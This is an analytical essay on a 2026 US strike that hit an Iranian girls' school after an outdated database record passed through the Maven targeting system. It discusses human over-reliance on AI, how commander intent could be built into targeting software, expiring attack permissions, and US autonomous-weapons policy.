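The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. A year later the school had brightly painted walls, play markings and a soccer pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Central Command gave high priority to the Guard's naval division, and staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets.

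Within a week of the school strike, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Central Command then appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). On March 11, officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likely cause and that new technology was unlikely to be to blame.

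In September, officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that they blamed a combination of outdated intelligence, haste, too much reliance on AI and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the school site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. Also in September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

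The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Iran school strike. In October, its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The causes were still not public on November 22, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarizes an article in *The Atlantic*.

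#### AI's part in the strike

The officials said that the school site went into Maven with its outdated classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told the newspaper that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that the company had since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and that the function had already caught some anomalies.

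All this comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished report. The Straits Times gives a similar account but credits it to a Bloomberg investigation, which is apparently the same reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also writes in the same passage that AI's role is unclear.

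Several important facts are still unknown:

- whether an algorithm proposed or ranked the school as a target, or people chose it from what Maven displayed
- whether a language model had any part in it
- whether Maven showed the age of the record
- how long anyone examined the site before approving it
- whether a staff working by hand from the same database would have made the same mistake

The known error was in the database. No published account describes software mistaking an image of a school for a military building. The best-supported criticism of Maven's use is that some users wrongly believed it was checking the data.

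The strike also shows that several layers of approval can add little protection against error. Targets normally pass through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, only about 3% of errors would get past them all. But if all five rely on the same outdated record, nearly every error in that record could get through. One person comparing the record with a recent image might catch more of these errors than four more reviewers relying on the record alone.

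### Can people supply the judgment in advance?

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that final approval is too late for human control, because software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the commander few real choices. Requiring approval of every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead build the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the acceptable risk into the software before the operation.

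They are right that the final decision comes late. Whoever gave the last approval for Minab was reviewing a target that had already passed every earlier stage, on a day when the government wanted many strikes. A software rule that held back every target without a recent check for civilian use would have applied much earlier, and to the whole list.

Their own design is harder to assess because it is still a proposal without test results. It treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, with lasting aims at the low frequencies and quick reactions at the high ones. A weighting function preserves the lasting aims and strengthens or weakens the reactions depending on the situation. It is unclear how frequency would separate what matters from what doesn't, because news of a ceasefire, for example, arrives suddenly but should override almost everything else.

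The opposing argument is that circumstances change after people set the limits. Just Security describes a commander who approves a drone swarm attack on a specific tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the approval lets the drones hunt the tanks one by one, or how far the commander would be responsible if the drones attacked an unlawful target.

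At sea the problem can be worse. If six missile boats capable of 30 knots scatter, after 20 minutes each could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its starting point, an area of about 314 square nautical miles that might contain dozens of fishing boats. The commander approved an attack on an easily recognised group, but the drones would now be looking for single small boats among many others.

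A commander's aims can change too, and the drones' sensors cannot detect the change. An admiral who at noon wanted the boats sunk may want them left alone at one o'clock, because the boats' government has offered to talk.

This objection is serious, but it also applies to approval, because the officer who approves a Tomahawk launch judges the situation an hour before impact. In both cases, the force of the objection depends on how old the judgment will be when the weapon strikes and how much could have changed by then. In the missile attack, limits that the captain reviewed an hour earlier may still be sound, whereas the judgment that the Minab site was military was about nine years out of date.

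Permission to attack can include conditions that end it. Permission to attack a group of boats, for example, might end if they spread more than two miles apart, if another vessel comes among them, or if 15 minutes pass without a new sensor report. Software can check all of these, but a person must still be able to withdraw permission for reasons the software can't detect, and this requires a working link to the weapon. Where jamming is likely, the permission should expire sooner, even though some weapons will then turn back from real targets.

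### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require constant human control, and nobody has formally defined "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

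Allies use similarly flexible language. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility, according to the Australian Army's website The Cove.

The directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets would seem to fall outside it, even if people approve nearly everything it suggests. Just Security calls it unclear where AI that plans and carries out several steps would fit, and urges the Pentagon to settle this.

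The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reporters saw the document, and NDTV carried their story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as ones where people initiate actions, and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would shift the human role from approving actions toward vetoing them. The doctrine also raises the possibility of fully autonomous systems, warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is compatible with the doctrine if the official meant only present systems.

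On June 5 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that commanders can control and for faster adoption. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can, without federal approval, disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on. Officers would therefore keep the power to stop the system, while its manufacturer would need federal approval to do so.

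Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the update would prevent friendly fire and whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. The deadline was September 3. There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the 2023 wording is the latest reliable text.

Congress may put some of that wording into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require the military to design and use these systems so that people keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force. In October, House and Senate negotiators were still working on a final bill, and both chambers' drafts would force the release of the Minab report. A law would be harder for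 the Pentagon to change than a directive, but unless Congress defines "appropriate", officers would still have to work out whether 14 minutes per target is enough.

The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI are guidance, not binding rules, and its projects don't always follow them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the principles across the department had permission to hire ten people but had three in February.
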